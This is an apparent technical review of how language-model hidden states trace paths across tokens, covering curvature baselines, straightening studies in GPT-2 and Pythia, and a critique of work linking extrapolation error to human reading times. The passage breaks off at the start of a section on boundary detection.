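Each hidden state appears in two successive difference vectors, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second. This makes the path through the states tend to double back, even when the states are unrelated. Any test of whether the path keeps its direction has to allow for this.

The usual measure is curvature, the angle θ between two successive differences. With v_t = h_{t+1} − h_t,

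cos θ = (v_t · v_{t+1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖)

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, 90° means it makes a right-angle turn, and 180° means it reverses. Studies usually average the angle over a sentence or a longer text.

### The expected angle

The dot product of two successive differences expands to

v_t · v_{t+1} = h_{t+1} · h_{t+2} − h_{t+1} · h_{t+1} − h_t · h_{t+2} + h_t · h_{t+1}

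Subtracting the common mean from every state changes neither difference, so we can use mean-subtracted states here. The four products then average s²ρ(1), s², s²ρ(2) and s²ρ(1), where ρ is the autocorrelation measured earlier. They combine to s²(2ρ(1) − 1 − ρ(2)). Dividing by the average squared step length, 2s²(1 − ρ(1)), gives

cos θ ≈ −1/2 + (ρ(1) − ρ(2)) / (2(1 − ρ(1)))

If the states are independent, both autocorrelations are 0 and the cosine is −1/2, so the angle is 120°. In a space with many dimensions, three independent states are about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The two successive differences are sides of this triangle, and the change in direction from one to the next is about 120°. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same angle for any three vectors of similar length that sum to zero,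 as the sides of a triangle do when followed in order. It contrasts this with the 90° between independent random directions.

The 90° figure applies to a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. Real states could lie between these cases. If ρ(1) = 0.6 and ρ(2) = 0.4, the cosine is −0.5 + 0.2/0.8 = −0.25, and the angle is about 104.5°.

| Process | ρ(1) | ρ(2) | Angle from the formula |
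|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 0 | 0 | 120° |
| 30% slow content that keeps 0.9 of its value at each token, 70% new content | 0.27 | 0.24 | 119° |
| New content plus a quarter of the previous token's | 0.24 | 0 | 110° |
| The worked example | 0.60 | 0.40 | 104.5° |
| Drift (each state is 0.9 times the last, plus noise) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 93° |
| Arrow (turns 12 degrees at each token) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 12° |

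For processes like Drift, in which each state is φ times the previous state plus noise, the cosine simplifies to −(1 − φ)/2. The angle therefore falls from 120° to 90° as φ rises from 0 to 1. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, found the same relationship by simulation, regardless of the number of dimensions. They used it to study brain scans of two people listening to a story. The scans were too noisy to measure angles directly, so they estimated φ instead and took its higher values in later language areas as a sign of straighter paths.

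An angle is below 90° only when similarity falls more from lag 1 to lag 2 than from lag 0 to lag 1. This is unusual, and it never happens when similarity fades by a constant proportion with each token. It happens in Arrow, where autocorrelation falls by 0.02 over the first token and by 0.06 over the second.

Neither a constant mean nor a text's own offset affects any of these values. If the offset accounts for a share q of the variance, it multiplies both ρ(1) − ρ(2) and 1 − ρ(1) by 1 − q, so their ratio stays the same. Curvature is therefore more robust to these shifts than cosine similarity, provided that researchers compare it with 120° rather than 90°.

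This choice of baseline can change the interpretation. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) compares the updates to a model's hidden state on consecutive turns of a reasoning task. Its measure, κ, had a negative median for most combinations of task and model, which the paper interprets as each update tending to reverse the one before. If the updates are plain differences between turns, unrelated states would give a κ of −0.5. A negative κ alone would then not be evidence of reversal, although the more negative values in failed episodes could still be meaningful.

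### When the approximation fails

The formula divides an average dot product by an average squared length, while studies average the angles, which can give a different result. For example, Jump, the imaginary process that moves only occasionally, has the same autocorrelation as Drift, so the formula gives 93° for both. But Jump's angles are defined only when the state moves twice in a row. The three states involved are then independent, so the average angle is 120°.

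Dominant coordinates make individual angles scatter more widely, but they don't by themselves change the null value of 120°. With only one coordinate, the extreme case, every angle is either 0° or 180°. The angle is 180° whenever the middle of three successive values is the highest or the lowest, which happens two-thirds of the time if the values are independent, so the average is still 120°.

Dominant coordinates become a problem when they behave differently from the rest. Suppose that one coordinate accounts for 90% of the average squared step and takes independent values from token to token, while the other 767 follow a random walk. The formula gives 117°. If the steps are normally distributed, the average of the angles would be about 110°, because at some positions the dominant coordinate moves very little and the angle depends mostly on the others. Neither number describes both kinds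 of coordinate well.

An extreme state at a single token can also affect the average angle, depending on its position. In the middle of a text, it produces a huge step out and a huge step back, 180° apart, both nearly perpendicular to the ordinary steps on either side. The three angles are then about 90°, 180° and 90°, which average 120°, the same as without the extreme state.

At the first token, however, an extreme state affects only one angle. The first step, away from the extreme state, is very large and the second is ordinary, so the angle between them is about 90°. In a text of 12 tokens, which has 10 angles, this lowers the average from 120° to 117°, even if all the states are independent.

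### The first measurements in language models

The idea that prediction favors straight paths comes from research on vision. The pixels of a video change in complicated ways from frame to frame, which makes them hard to extrapolate. Hénaff and colleagues (2019) proposed that the visual system transforms the frames so that its internal states follow straighter paths, and found support for this in human perception and later in the visual cortex of macaques. They found no straightening in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and suggested that straightening might require training on prediction.

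Language models are trained on prediction, so *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) tests the idea on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 coordinates. The paper uses 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words from books, newspapers and websites. For each sentence and layer, it averages the angles, then subtracts the average angle in the first layer.

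Curvature fell from the early layers to the middle ones. After that it stayed level in some sentences and rose again in others. An untrained copy of GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the effect.

The supplement gives the absolute angles. Random points in 1,600 dimensions averaged 119.99°, the input layer about 120°, and the middle layers about 110°. So the path becomes straighter in the middle layers, but it still turns by more than a right angle at a typical token. A Drift-like process would give the same 110° angle if each state kept only about 0.32 of the previous one.

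Across five models from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, the fall in curvature grew roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained four 12-layer GPT-2 models on different amounts of text. Curvature hardly fell in the model trained on 1 million words, and fell progressively more in those trained on 10 million and 100 million. Training on 1 billion words did not change the size of the fall further, but absolute curvature continued to decrease. Curvature must therefore have decreased in the first layer too, so measuring change from that layer can hide some of the effect of training.

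Hosseini and Fedorenko also compared human sentences with the model's own continuations. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and generated the next seven tokens of each, always taking the most probable one. From about layer 7 onward, the generated versions were straighter than the originals, with the largest gap around layer 20. This method tends to produce stock phrases, and one example, "He is a very good player, he is a", repeats its own opening. But the gap remained when they sampled from the 20 most probable tokens, and when they generated 14 tokens instead of seven.

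Straighter sentences tended to be less surprising. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given its context, which here was the previous two words. The correlation between a sentence's average surprisal and its average curvature was close to zero in early layers and peaked around layer 20, but it was weak even there, with all plotted values below 0.25. Surprisal based on syntax gave a similar pattern. Word frequency gave a weaker one, so common words alone don't explain the relationship.

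### What could lower the angle by ten degrees

Hosseini and Fedorenko mention two explanations that fit their results. Training to predict future words might directly favor states that change linearly. Or prediction might benefit from slowly changing context, which would make the states change more slowly and therefore look straighter. They suggest training models on artificial texts that differ in how far back the useful context goes. Straightening only where the useful context was long would support the second explanation.

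The formula makes very slow content an unlikely cause, however, because such content contributes almost nothing to the differences. In the table above, slow content that makes up 30% of the variance lowers the angle by only one degree. A mixture of persistent and new content could produce an angle of 110° only if at least 73% of the variance were persistent. At 73%, the persistent content would have to lose about a third of its value at each token, so it would last only a few tokens, too short for a topic. Slower content would need a larger share, about 84% if it kept 90% of its value at each token.

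Attention could produce the straightening more simply, by copying some information from the previous position. If every state contains its own token's content plus a quarter of the previous token's, the angle is 110° even when successive tokens are unrelated. In Hosseini and Fedorenko's ablation test, disabling attention in an early layer reduced the straightening more than disabling other components did, which fits this explanation. A fixed amount of copying would not explain why predictable sentences are straighter, but a model might copy more between words in the same phrase.

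The first token may also contribute to the fall in average curvature, if its state is as extreme in GPT-2 XL as in the smallest GPT-2. Hosseini and Fedorenko's definition of curvature starts with the first token of the sentence, and they don't mention leaving it out. An extreme first state would lower the average by 30° divided by the number of angles, or 3° for a sentence of 12 tokens. An untrained model would not show this fall if it has no extreme first state.

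This can't be the whole explanation. The generated and human sentences share their first three tokens, and therefore this angle, so the gap between them must come from later in the sentence. But this effect could still account for a substantial part of a ten-degree fall, and repeating the measurement without the first token would show whether it does.

Hosseini and Fedorenko also found straightening in two more transformers, Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, and in RWKV, a recurrent network, all of which predict the next token. They found it too in the later layers of BERT, which is bidirectional and does not predict the next token. A model with access to later tokens has less need to extrapolate from earlier ones, so the BERT result is some evidence for a more general cause, such as the mixing of content between neighbouring tokens.

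### Curvature and the model's uncertainty

Averaging the angles over a sentence can't show whether a bend at one token makes the next prediction harder. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini examined individual tokens in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. For each token, they averaged the three most recent angles and compared the result with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the model spreads probability more widely across tokens. They tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on short sentences and on passages from LAMBADA, whose last words people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

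Higher curvature went with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. The correlation peaked at around 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variance in entropy. In the straightest layers, curvature accounted for more of the variance than the length of the states or the length of the steps did. King and colleagues also tested whether adding curvature to a token's overall frequency improves prediction.

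Their measurement avoids the first-token problem. They analysed only tokens after the sixth, and none of the angles they averaged involves the first or second state.

The link also developed during training. In Pythia-2.8B's early checkpoints, curvature was high in every layer and only weakly correlated with entropy. About 0.7% of the way through training, curvature fell sharply in the early and middle layers and the correlation rose. The timing is consistent with a connection between the two, though many other abilities could appear at the same stage.

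To look for a causal effect, King and colleagues changed single hidden states in a middle layer and let the model finish its computation. They made 300 changes at each position, each a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and calculated the correlation between the resulting changes in curvature and entropy. They found no reliable correlation for changes in arbitrary directions, in a random plane, or in the plane in which hidden states vary most. The correlation was positive for changes along the main directions of the text's own difference vectors, and largest for changes within the plane of the two latest steps.

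King and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to curvature along its own path but not in other directions. This contrast is partly due to dimension. When the current state moves slightly, the angle responds mainly to movement in one direction, which lies in the plane of the last two steps. A random change in 1,600 dimensions moves the state very little in that direction, and nearly all of its effect on entropy comes from the others. The correlation between angle and entropy would therefore be close to zero even if entropy did respond to the angle. Within the plane, only one other direction can add noise. The researchers reweighted the results to make the curvature changes comparable in size, but this doesn't remove the entropy changes from other directions.

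The consistently positive sign is more informative, because an irrelevant direction would raise entropy at some tokens and lower it at others. But straightening the path also changes the content of the state, because reducing the angle requires adding some of the previous step, which contains what the previous token contributed. Entropy may fall because the state contains more of this content, not because the path is straighter. In late layers of Pythia-2.8B, the correlation turned negative. King and colleagues attribute this to a more general disruption, since the changes there also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

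They then trained three groups of 12-layer GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, with three models per group, each from a different random start. For the first group, the training objective included a small term that penalized curvature in layers 7 and 8. The second group had the same term with its sign reversed, which rewarded curvature, and the third group was trained without the term. The penalty reduced curvature and the reward increased it, while validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out text, was similar in all three groups.

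The straighter models had slightly lower entropy than the ordinary ones on all three test datasets, and the more curved models had higher entropy on two of them. The comparison covers only sentences whose curvature changed in the intended direction in both groups, so the effect on an average sentence could be smaller.

These models are the best evidence so far that changing curvature changes a model's confidence. They are also evidence against the idea that straightness improves prediction, because the straighter models were more confident without being noticeably more accurate, and the more curved models did about as well as the rest. Applying the penalty to other layers consistently increased validation loss. However, King and colleagues cite *Semantic Tube Prediction*, in which a related training objective that favors locally straight paths allowed models to learn from less data.

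### Straightening within a context

If straighter paths help prediction, a path might become straighter as a model learns from the text it is given. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-27B. They report changes in angle relative to the first layer but don't state the absolute values in the text, so readers can't tell whether a given change brings the angle below 90°.

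On 600 LAMBADA passages, straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25 and declined toward the end of the network. It was weaker when the researchers shuffled the tokens before giving them to the model, which shows that the effect depends on the text making sense. Shuffling the hidden states after the model has computed them would instead show the average angle that the same states produce in random order.

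For a more controlled test, Hosseini and colleagues assigned 36 common words to the squares of a 6 × 6 grid and generated long texts by walking at random between neighbouring squares. A model that infers the grid can narrow the next word to at most four neighbours. The researchers measured the path over new five-word walks, placed near the beginning or end of a text of up to 1,024 tokens.

By the end of the text, the model scored neighbouring words well above the rest, and the paths in the middle layers were 0.75 standard deviations straighter than near the beginning. Over five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the average score given to neighbours. This is weaker evidence than such a high figure would usually be, because there are only five points and both quantities rise with context. Having seen the same five-word walk once before made almost no difference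 to the straightening, so the model was not simply copying.

A harder version hid the grid by giving each of its 16 squares four related words and showing a random one of the four at each step. Paths again became straighter with more context, even over steps between words that had never followed each other in the text, though the increase for those steps was smaller (0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for ordinary steps). The model could predict these steps only by inferring that the squares were connected.

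However, the grid is an odd choice for studying linear extrapolation, because the direction of one step in a random walk doesn't help predict the direction of the next, except near the edges. If the hidden states simply came to encode positions on the grid, the angle between successive differences would fall from 120° toward the 90° of a random walk, and the path would look straighter even though its direction was still unpredictable. The model succeeds because it encodes the current position on the grid, which it needs to predict the neighbours.

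Hosseini and colleagues checked their result with three other measures. Menger curvature adds little, because once each step is scaled to length 1, it depends only on the same angle (it equals 2 sin(θ/2)). The other two are more independent of that angle. With more context, the states along a test walk occupied fewer effective dimensions and spread more along a single main direction.

Tasks with a question-and-answer format gave a different pattern. In one, the model saw a series of countries with their capitals and had to complete the next pair. The researchers divided each pair into the question, the fixed formatting before the answer, and the answer itself, and analysed only cases where the final answer was correct. As the number of examples grew, the path became steadily straighter over the formatting. It became less straight over the question after the first example, and its straightness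 over the answer did not change significantly.

Straightness and learning were even more clearly separate in riddles with multiple-choice answers. With eight examples in the context, the path was straighter over the list of choices than with no examples, but a full standard deviation less straight over the answer. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different tasks, and that only some of these straighten the path. Another reading is that the path straightens over repeated and predictable sequences of tokens, such as fixed formatting, whether or not they matter to the task. On either reading, curvature is not a safe general measure of how well a model has understood its context. The study did not intervene on the states, so it doesn't show that straightening causes better predictions, even in the grid task.

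### Whether straighter paths help extrapolation

All of these studies motivate straightness by linear extrapolation, the idea that a model can estimate its next state by continuing the line through its recent states. The measured angles allow a direct check of the simplest version of this idea.

Suppose two successive steps have the same length L. Someone who predicts that the next state will equal the current one makes a squared error of L². Someone who repeats the last step makes a squared error of

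‖v_{t+1} − v_t‖² = 2L²(1 − cos θ)

This is smaller than L² only if cos θ is greater than 1/2, so repeating the last step beats predicting no change only when the angle is below 60°.

Predicting a shorter step in the same direction might do better than repeating the last step in full. If both steps have length L and the angle between them is θ, predicting a times the last step gives a squared error of L²(1 − 2a cos θ + a²), which is smallest when a = cos θ. When θ is above 90°, cos θ is negative, so the best prediction points opposite to the last step.

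| Angle | Squared error of repeating the last step | Best multiple of the last step | Squared error of the best multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 3.00 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 110° | 2.68 | −0.34 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12° | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

All errors in the table are relative to predicting no change. At 110°, the angle in GPT-2 XL's middle layers, repeating the last step gives 2.68 times the error of predicting no change. Even when steps differ in length, moving any distance in the direction of the last step makes the prediction worse if the angle is above 90°.

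The last step becomes less useful as the angle falls from 120° to 110°, with its best multiple removing a quarter of the error at 120° but only an eighth at 110°. Stepping back toward the previous state helps because an unusual state tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the step back also moves toward the average. This advantage disappears as the angle approaches 90°, and extrapolating forward helps only below 90°.

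Predictions can nevertheless improve as the angle falls, if the steps also become shorter. In a Drift-like process, the best prediction is φ times the current state (measured from the mean), and the previous state adds nothing. As φ grows, the error and the angle both fall because neighbouring states become more similar, not because the states continue along a line.

The hypothesis could still hold if the model extrapolates in only part of the space. Lubana and colleagues report that the part of the state that the context predicts forms smooth paths across tokens, and they compare this to temporal straightening. The measured angle is consistent with such a part. If a tenth of the average squared step came from directions in which the path was perfectly straight, and the rest came from independent states, the overall cosine would be 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, or about 110°. But copying a quarter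 of the previous token's content gives the same angle, so the average alone can't show that a straight part exists. A researcher would have to choose the directions on one set of texts, then measure the angle and the extrapolation error within them on another, because choosing and testing on the same texts would favor directions that happened to look straight.

The model might also predict the next state with a learned map instead of a straight line. *Future Lens* (2023) trains a linear function to estimate the final-layer state at a later position from a single state at the current one. Such a function can rotate and stretch the state and doesn't need the previous step, so it can work at any angle between successive differences. For example, a state that moves around the corners of an equilateral triangle turns by 120° at every step, the same as independent states, yet a rotation predicts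 it perfectly. But if the model can predict the next state this way, there is no longer a reason to expect straight paths.

*Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) shows what more direct evidence could look like. It trained image networks to produce straight paths, extrapolated their states in a line, and decoded the extrapolated states to see what the networks would predict. These were nearly as easy to decode as the states for the current frame. For language models, Barenholtz comes closest to such a test by measuring how far each word's state is from a line fitted to the states of the previous three words.

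## Extrapolating the path and predicting reading times

Barenholtz tests whether people read more slowly at words that move a model's hidden state off the line it had been following, and finds a small association. The association may be real, but there is much less evidence that it comes from the direction of the path, because unrelated states would produce nearly the same directional measurements.

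### Surprisal, displacement and extrapolation error

The standard predictor of reading time is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

Two equally probable words have the same surprisal even if one continues the current thought and the other changes course. Barenholtz proposes that readers take longer on the word that changes course. He argues that speakers and writers plan a few words ahead, so text has a short-lived momentum that readers could follow.

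Hidden states can contain information that surprisal does not. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) measured distances between the states of ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a sentence, and detected possible misreadings that did not show up in the surprisal of the next word. Barenholtz instead applies two measures to successive states within one sentence.

Displacement is the length of the latest step, ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖. Extrapolation error is the distance between the actual state and a linear forecast. To make the forecast, he fits a straight line to the states of the preceding few words by least squares and extends it by one word. With three preceding words, this gives

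predicted h_t = −(2/3)h_{t−3} + (1/3)h_{t−2} + (4/3)h_{t−1}

For example, if one coordinate has been 1, 2 and 3, the forecast is 4. If the next value is 3, the displacement is 0 and the error is 1. If it is 6, the displacement is 3 and the error is 2.

### Garden-path sentences

The first dataset contains sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell." Barenholtz used 24 such items, each with an unambiguous version. More than 2,000 people had read them one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next. He analysed the word that resolves the ambiguity and the two words after it, which gave 95,173 observations.

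In the smallest GPT-2, the extrapolation error at the resolving word was substantially higher in the ambiguous versions. To test whether this error also predicted reading times, he started with a regression on word length, word position, word frequency and the reading time of the previous word. He then added surprisal, followed by extrapolation error. The table shows the improvement in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a 2-point penalty for each added predictor.

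| Predictor added | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | −1.9 |
| Error, layer 6, three-word window | 10.7 |
| Error, layer 6, five-word window | 0.0 |
| Error, layer 6, seven-word window | 31.4 |
| Error, layer 12, five-word window | 56.4 |

The table shows no clear preferred window length. The seven-word window improved the fit three times as much as the three-word window, and the five-word window made no difference. These results contradict Barenholtz's claim that the three-word fit at layer 6 consistently did better than longer windows, and leave little support for the suggestion that three words may be roughly how far ahead people plan.

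The many observations cover at most 144 different word positions (24 items, two versions and three words). The main regression allows average reading speed to differ between participants but not between items, so it treats thousands of readings of the same word as more independent than they are. Barenholtz acknowledges that the effect weakens when items can differ too, but points out that this adjustment could also remove a real effect, because extrapolation error varies mainly between items.

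The improvement was 13.1 in GPT-2 Large but only 1.6 in GPT-2 Medium, with p = .058.

### Natural Stories

The second dataset avoids the problem of having so few items. The Natural Stories corpus consists of ten stories with about 10,000 words in total, and Barenholtz used 845,479 reading times from 181 people. Surprisal and extrapolation error were almost uncorrelated (r = .044).

He divided the words into thirds by surprisal and into thirds by extrapolation error. Log reading time was 0.039 higher for words with high surprisal and low error than for words low on both. It was 0.008 higher for words with low surprisal and high error, and 0.047 higher for words high on both, which equals the sum of the other two differences. For a word that normally takes 350 milliseconds to read, high surprisal would add about 14 milliseconds and high error about 3. These appear to be plain averages, so differences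 in word length or frequency could explain part of either increase.

With the controls included, adding extrapolation error improved AIC by only 2.5 in the smallest GPT-2, which corresponds to p = .03. The Bayesian information criterion, which Barenholtz also uses for the garden-path data, has a larger penalty that grows with the number of observations. By that criterion, adding the error would make this model about 9 points worse. However, he reports that the effect became stronger in a regression that also allowed for differences between stories.

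Two Pythia models gave much larger improvements, 67.0 for Pythia-160M and 13.3 for Pythia-410M, even though he used data from only 100 readers to test them. An effect of the same size should produce a smaller improvement with fewer readers. The quantity that predicts reading time therefore seems to be much stronger in Pythia-160M's states than in GPT-2's, which is a reason to doubt that the measure captures one general property of language.

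### The displacement control

A large extrapolation error might only mean that the state moved a long way. To check this, Barenholtz entered displacement and error in the same regression for the smallest GPT-2. Larger displacement was associated with faster reading (coefficient −0.008, p = .004) and larger error with slower reading (+0.001, p = .012). He concludes that a large change helps readers when it continues the path and hinders them when it departs from the path.

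In Pythia, both measures predicted reading time in the same direction, which Barenholtz attributes to differences in how the models encode position. But his main evidence that extrapolation error reflects more than the size of a change was that the two measures had opposite signs in other results. Without that evidence, extrapolation error in Pythia, where the association is strongest, may reflect only the size of the change.

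The GPT-2 coefficients are also puzzling. Their sizes and significance levels imply that the standard error for displacement is at least four times that for extrapolation error. If Barenholtz standardized both predictors, as he says he did for all continuous predictors, this should happen only if the other variables predict displacement almost perfectly. The displacement coefficient would then be sensitive to small changes in the regression model. If the other variables don't predict displacement that well, the table may report the two coefficients on different scales.

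Sentence boundaries could produce the negative sign even if continuing a path has no benefit. He and colleagues studied the same stories with Qwen3-4B. Reading slowed toward the end of a sentence, was slowest at the last word, and sped up immediately afterward. The cosine distance between successive hidden states was largest just after the boundary, so long steps coincided with fast reading at the start of a sentence. Barenholtz's list of controls doesn't include sentence boundaries, and He and colleagues found that boundary status explained reading time well beyond their measures of grammatical and semantic difficulty.

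### Direction preservation in unrelated states

Barenholtz also measured direction preservation, the absolute cosine between the fitted line and a later step, and compared it with the 0.029 expected for random directions. With a three-word window, the value at layer 6 was 0.44 for the step to the current word, then 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08 for the next three steps. He concludes that the path keeps its direction for about one word.

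However, 0.029 is the wrong null value for the first step. The least-squares line through three states has the direction h_{t−1} − h_{t−3}, and the current step is h_t − h_{t−1}. Both contain h_{t−1}, with opposite signs, so for independent states the cosine is −1/2, as it is between successive differences. The negative sign means that the path tends to reverse, but taking the absolute value removes the sign and gives a score of 0.50.

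With a five-word window, the line's direction is proportional to

−2h_{t−5} − h_{t−4} + h_{t−2} + 2h_{t−1}

For independent states with variance s², this has an average squared length of 10s², compared with 2s² for the current step, and the dot product of the two averages −2s². The cosine is −2/√20, so the score is 0.447. Barenholtz measured 0.39. (These null values, and the other calculations for independent states and imaginary processes that follow, are original and not published results.)

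Both measurements are therefore slightly below what unrelated states would give. If each state kept a fifth of the previous one, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.41, close to the measured 0.44 and 0.39. If the path wandered in small random steps, with neighbouring states very similar, the score would be close to 0.029. A score of 0.44 could in principle come from a path that continues forward, but Hosseini and Fedorenko measured angles of about 110° to 120° in GPT-2 XL, which makes reversal much more likely. Reporting the cosine with its sign would distinguish the two.

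The step after the current one, h_{t+1} − h_t, shares no state with the fitted line. If the states were independent, the expected cosine would therefore fall to zero and the score to its random baseline. The fall from 0.44 to 0.10 does not require momentum that lasts one word and then disappears. The remaining 0.10 is above the random baseline of 0.029, but that baseline assumes that the states use all 768 dimensions equally. Two random directions in about 64 equally used dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.10.

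Barenholtz also found that direction preservation was lower at more surprising words (r = −0.10) and interprets this as disruption of the path. But independent states, which form no path, could produce the same result if surprising words have states farther from the mean. For example, if the current state's squared distance from the mean is three times the usual value, the score for independent states falls from 0.50 to about 0.35.

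### The final layer

Layer 12 behaves differently. With a three-word window, direction preservation was 0.61 at the current step and 0.54 at each of the next three. Barenholtz describes this as a persistent directional structure. Overlap can't explain the 0.54, since those later steps share no states with the line.

A dominant coordinate could explain the four measurements, because it raises the absolute cosine between independent vectors. Suppose that one coordinate follows a normal distribution and carries 85% of the variance, while the rest is spread evenly over the other 767. For independent states, the average absolute cosine is then about 0.54 at every later step and about 0.61 at the current step, where the overlap adds a little. These values match all four measurements, and the 85% share is the only number assumed.

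| | Current step | Each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, measured | 0.44 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Independent states, variance spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Layer 12, measured | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Independent states, one coordinate with 85% of the variance | 0.61 | 0.54 |

This match doesn't prove that one coordinate is responsible, since several coordinates or a different distribution could give similar values. But GPT-2's last layer is known to have coordinates with very high variance. The lack of any decline over three steps also fits a fixed property of the space better than momentum, which should fade.

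A shuffled control like the one Cagnetta and Acevedo used for autocorrelation, with the first token left out, would test whether the path has a persistent direction. A sharp fall in the layer 12 values of about 0.61 and 0.54 after shuffling would show that it does. If the values stayed about the same, they would not depend on word order.

### What extrapolation error contains

The linear forecast is a poor one for unrelated states. Its expected squared error is

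s²(1 + 4/9 + 1/9 + 16/9) = (10/3)s²

The 1 comes from the current state and the other terms from the three states in the forecast. Predicting no change gives an error of 2s², and predicting the mean gives s². Even in a random walk, where neighbouring states are similar, the linear forecast has 14/9 times the squared error of predicting no change. The linear forecast beats predicting no change only if steps tend to continue in the same direction. Barenholtz doesn't report whether his forecasts beat predicting no change or predicting the mean, and without that comparison a low extrapolation error is not evidence that a word continued an established path.

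Under this formula, if the states are independent, the previous word's state accounts for 53% (16/30) of the expected squared error and the current word's state for only 30%. A word can therefore have a high error mainly because the word before it was unusual.

A difficult word often slows reading on the words after it, an effect known as spillover. Barenholtz controls for the previous word's reading time, which captures part of the spillover, but not for that word's length, frequency or surprisal. Extrapolation error could therefore predict slower reading by carrying information about the previous word, even if the path's direction has no effect on readers.

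Displacement and extrapolation error both contain the current state and a large share of the previous one. Their squared lengths would have a correlation of about 0.82 if the states were independent and normally distributed, and about 0.64 if they followed a random walk. Barenholtz reports a correlation of only 0.16 between the two measures, so neither simple process fully describes his data.

Extreme states at the first token may explain the low correlation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a text's token states were averaged without removing the first position, one early token dominated the average so strongly that almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000.

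In Natural Stories, the forecast for the fourth word gives the first word's state a weight of −2/3, but that state is not used to calculate the fourth word's displacement. If the fourth word in each of the ten stories had a forecast error 150 standard deviations above the rest, those ten words out of 10,000 would reduce the correlation from 0.82 to about 0.17.

The same outliers would weaken the correlation between error and surprisal, and could largely determine the regression coefficient for extrapolation error. Barenholtz doesn't mention excluding the first token, and repeating the analysis without it would be an easy check. The outliers would affect his comparison of thirds much less, because it uses only the ranking of the errors.

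### Whether the association with reading time survives

The calculations above undermine the claims that text has measurable momentum at layer 6, that this momentum lasts about one word, and that departures from the path make reading harder. They don't show that the association between extrapolation error and reading time is false, since it appeared in both datasets and both model families, and a poorly understood measure can still predict reading time.

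The reading times themselves may also be wrong. languageMIT's *Natural Stories Corpus*, the repository that distributes the data, added a notice on 12 May 2025 that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned by one position. The notice recommends re-running analyses on the corrected version. Barenholtz doesn't say which release he used. If he used the original, his regressions matched each word's error with a neighbouring word's reading time, which would make the results especially hard to interpret because his measure already mixes adjacent words. The garden-path data come from a different source and would not be affected.

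Even if an association with reading times were confirmed, it would take a different kind of evidence to show that direction explains it. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicts eye-tracking measures directly from the hidden states at each layer, using regularized linear regression and no information about a path. Its results vary by measure, layer and language, and surprisal often predicts total reading time as well as the hidden states do, or better. Because a single state already contains information related to reading time, any function of several states could contain some of that information too.

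No one appears to have independently re-tested extrapolation error yet. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite Barenholtz's result and find a partial parallel to it. They measure resolution depth, or how far through a model's layers a word's surprisal keeps changing. Among equally surprising words, those with a higher resolution depth take longer to read, and so do the words after them.

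In one of their corpora, the most common late-resolving words include "and," "to" and "for." Barenholtz similarly found "and," "as" and "that" among the words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error. Both studies suggest that words that open a new phrase may be harder than their surprisal implies. This doesn't confirm the path account, because resolution depth measures change across layers, not from word to word.

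The design of Riccio and Maturo's study is more useful here than the parallel. They used eight reading corpora and ten models, and scored each predictor by how much it improved predictions on held-out texts. Their controls included the length, frequency and surprisal of the two preceding words. The improvement disappeared when they put the layers in random order and when they used untrained networks.

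Their results also show why a finding on ten stories needs replication. Resolution depth improved predictions when they pooled all the corpora (p = .001), but the average gain across corpora was not clearly above zero (p = .37). On Natural Stories, resolution depth improved predictions for three of the four Pythia models and worsened them for all three GPT-2 models. The improvements Barenholtz found on the same stories were also much larger for Pythia than for GPT-2, so the difference may depend more on these models and stories than on either measure.

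A comparable test of extrapolation error would use the corrected reading times, control for sentence boundaries and the properties of preceding words, and include displacement in every model. To isolate direction, it could also compare the real forecast with one that uses the same three preceding states in a different order. For example, exchanging h_{t−3} and h_{t−2} gives

predicted h_t = (1/3)h_{t−3} − (2/3)h_{t−2} + (4/3)h_{t−1}

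This keeps the previous word's large weight but no longer extends the fitted line. If it predicted reading time equally well, we would have no reason to attribute the association to the direction of the path.

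## Using differences to find boundaries and shifts in text

Researchers use differences between hidden states to find the places where a text changes, such as the end of a sentence, a new topic or an instruction that does not belong. The simplest detector scores the dissimilarity of each pair of neighbouring tokens, using either the distance between their hidden states or 1 minus the states' cosine similarity. It marks a boundary wherever the score peaks or passes a threshold.

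The detector relies on some content persisting through a passage and changing when the passage ends. But most of the typical difference between adjacent embeddings comes from the two tokens themselves, so the largest differences can appear wherever one type of token follows another.

### Comparing neighbours and comparing blocks

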